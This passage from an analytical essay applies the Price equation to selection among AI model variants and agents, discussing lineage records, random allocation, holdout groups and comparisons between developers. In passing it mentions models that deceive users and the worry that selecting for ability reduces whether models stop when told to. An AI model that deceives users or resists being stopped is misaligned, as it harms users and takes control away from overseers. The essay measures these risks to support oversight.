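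The same question can make the worry about cognitive ability measurable. Suppose a developer tests ten variants and releases the two that score highest on hard tasks. If it also records whether each variant stops when told to, the covariance between release and stopping shows whether this round of selection for ability reduced controllability. Neither side of the debate gives such figures. Boudry cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure how well a model behaves as its developers intend, but the improvement need not come from selection. He says laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour both by retraining a model and by selecting against the behaviour in later releases. Only a choice among variants counts as selection, so retraining counts as transmission.

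### Recording decisions

The easiest remedy is for developers to record their decisions. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a response to Müller and colleagues, Rana and Singh (2026) propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, model merges, reward models and deployment settings, among other things. These records are meant to show when a system has become a population that can evolve, but they would also supply most of the links that the Price equation needs.

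Deployment settings would not be enough to separate the two rules for teams A and B. If they show that team A serves the large customer, the analyst knows c, but c still varies in step with the share of note-writers. A dated entry reading "extra copies because of the customer's workload" would be more informative than any number of further columns. The entry should name all the agents the operator considered, including those not copied, so that the four that failed the speed test remain in the record with a fitness of zero.

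People don't always know or admit why they chose something, and they may give a reason afterwards. Even an honest reason, such as "Team A performed well", can be too vague to show whether notes improved the team's work. A reason recorded before the results arrive, such as a rule that any agent above a certain test score will get two copies, is harder to adjust later and easier to check against the copy counts.

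Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena leaderboard permanently publish the scores of all variants, including private ones, and limit how many a provider can test at once, for example to three. Arena's plan is more modest. If a provider tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena will label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. The new votes should remove most of the luck from that score, but the withdrawn variants would still be missing from the ancestor population.

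### Random allocation

Random allocation breaks the link between a decision and the trait, whereas logged reasons only describe the decision. If the operator assigns customers to teams at random, any correlation between customer size and the number of note-writers on a team is due to chance.

With few teams, random assignment can easily leave customer size confounded with the number of note-writers. Suppose an operator assigns two large customers at random among four teams, two with three note-writers each and two with one. In two of the six possible assignments, both large customers go to teams with the same number of note-writers, so the risk of complete confounding is one in three. With eight teams, half of each kind, and four large customers, the risk falls to 2 in 70. An operator with few teams can avoid it by assigning one large customer at random among the teams with many note-writers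 and the other among the teams with few.

The operator could instead add the instruction to write notes to randomly chosen prompts, then allocate copies as usual. This tests whether its allocation decisions respond to notes. Varying the prompts within a team estimates the effect of an agent's own habit, while estimating the effect of team composition requires giving teams different numbers of note-writers. The people who allocate copies shouldn't know about the experiment, or they may start paying attention to notes because of it.

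Randomising the copies themselves would remove selection altogether, as the neutral control in the simulated markets did.

Random allocation can hurt a business, since the largest customer may get an inexperienced team. It also measures the effect of notes under a policy the operator doesn't normally follow. If the operator usually gives large customers to note-writing teams on purpose, an experiment that assigns customers at random will miss the copies that notes bring by attracting those customers.

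### Holdout groups

When a company changes a default or retires a model, it can keep a random group of users, called a holdout group, on the old settings. Suppose it retires model X from its chat app but leaves X in the menu for 10% of users. Before the change, X handled 60% of sessions in the app. A month later, it handles 55% in the holdout group and none elsewhere. Users' slow drift away from X explains 5 points of the fall outside the holdout group, and the retirement explains the other 55.

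The holdout group has to be random. If the company lets users apply to keep the old model, the applicants will be those who like it most, and the old model's share among them may rise. Users may also influence one another, for instance by sharing instructions that work well only with the new model. Price holdouts raise a fairness problem, because some customers would knowingly pay more than others for the same service.

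A holdout also requires the company to keep the retired model running. That is reasonable if it retired the model to save money, but not if it did so because the model deceived its users. Holdouts are therefore poorly suited to studying the traits that matter most for safety. If the company withdrew the model from some regions before others, it can compare those regions instead, although they may also differ in other ways.

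Holdouts don't recover the invisible fraction, because users can't keep a variant that the developer never released. To measure it, the developer would have to send a small random sample of its rejected variants to the next stage of testing along with the accepted ones. The rejected variants' results would show whether the first test had removed agents that would have done well.

### Comparing developers

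An outsider can't randomise developers' decisions but can compare developers who make different ones. If note-writing spreads among the agents of a dozen developers with different customers, tests and prices, one operator's large contract is unlikely to be the cause. Boudry's argument about varied breeders supports this comparison, because breeders with different preferences should change a trait in different directions unless something else favours it.

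However, developers are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Boudry himself describes pressure across companies, regulators and consumers for obedient and helpful systems. Many companies also report ratings from the same leaderboard, Arena, and borrow methods from one another. A trait that spreads across all developers may therefore have one shared cause, such as the preferences of Arena's voters. Comparing developers that publish Arena ratings with those that don't would help test this, if there were enough of the latter.

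The comparison also depends on the records of discarded variants. Suppose two developers each test ten variants and release two, both of which write notes. The first developer's eight rejected variants also wrote notes, so the share of note-writers was 100% among both candidates and releases, and selection was zero. The second developer's eight rejected variants didn't write notes, so the share rose from 20% to 100%, which is selection of +0.8. The public lists of releases are identical, so an outsider would need records of both developers' rejected variants to tell the two cases apart.
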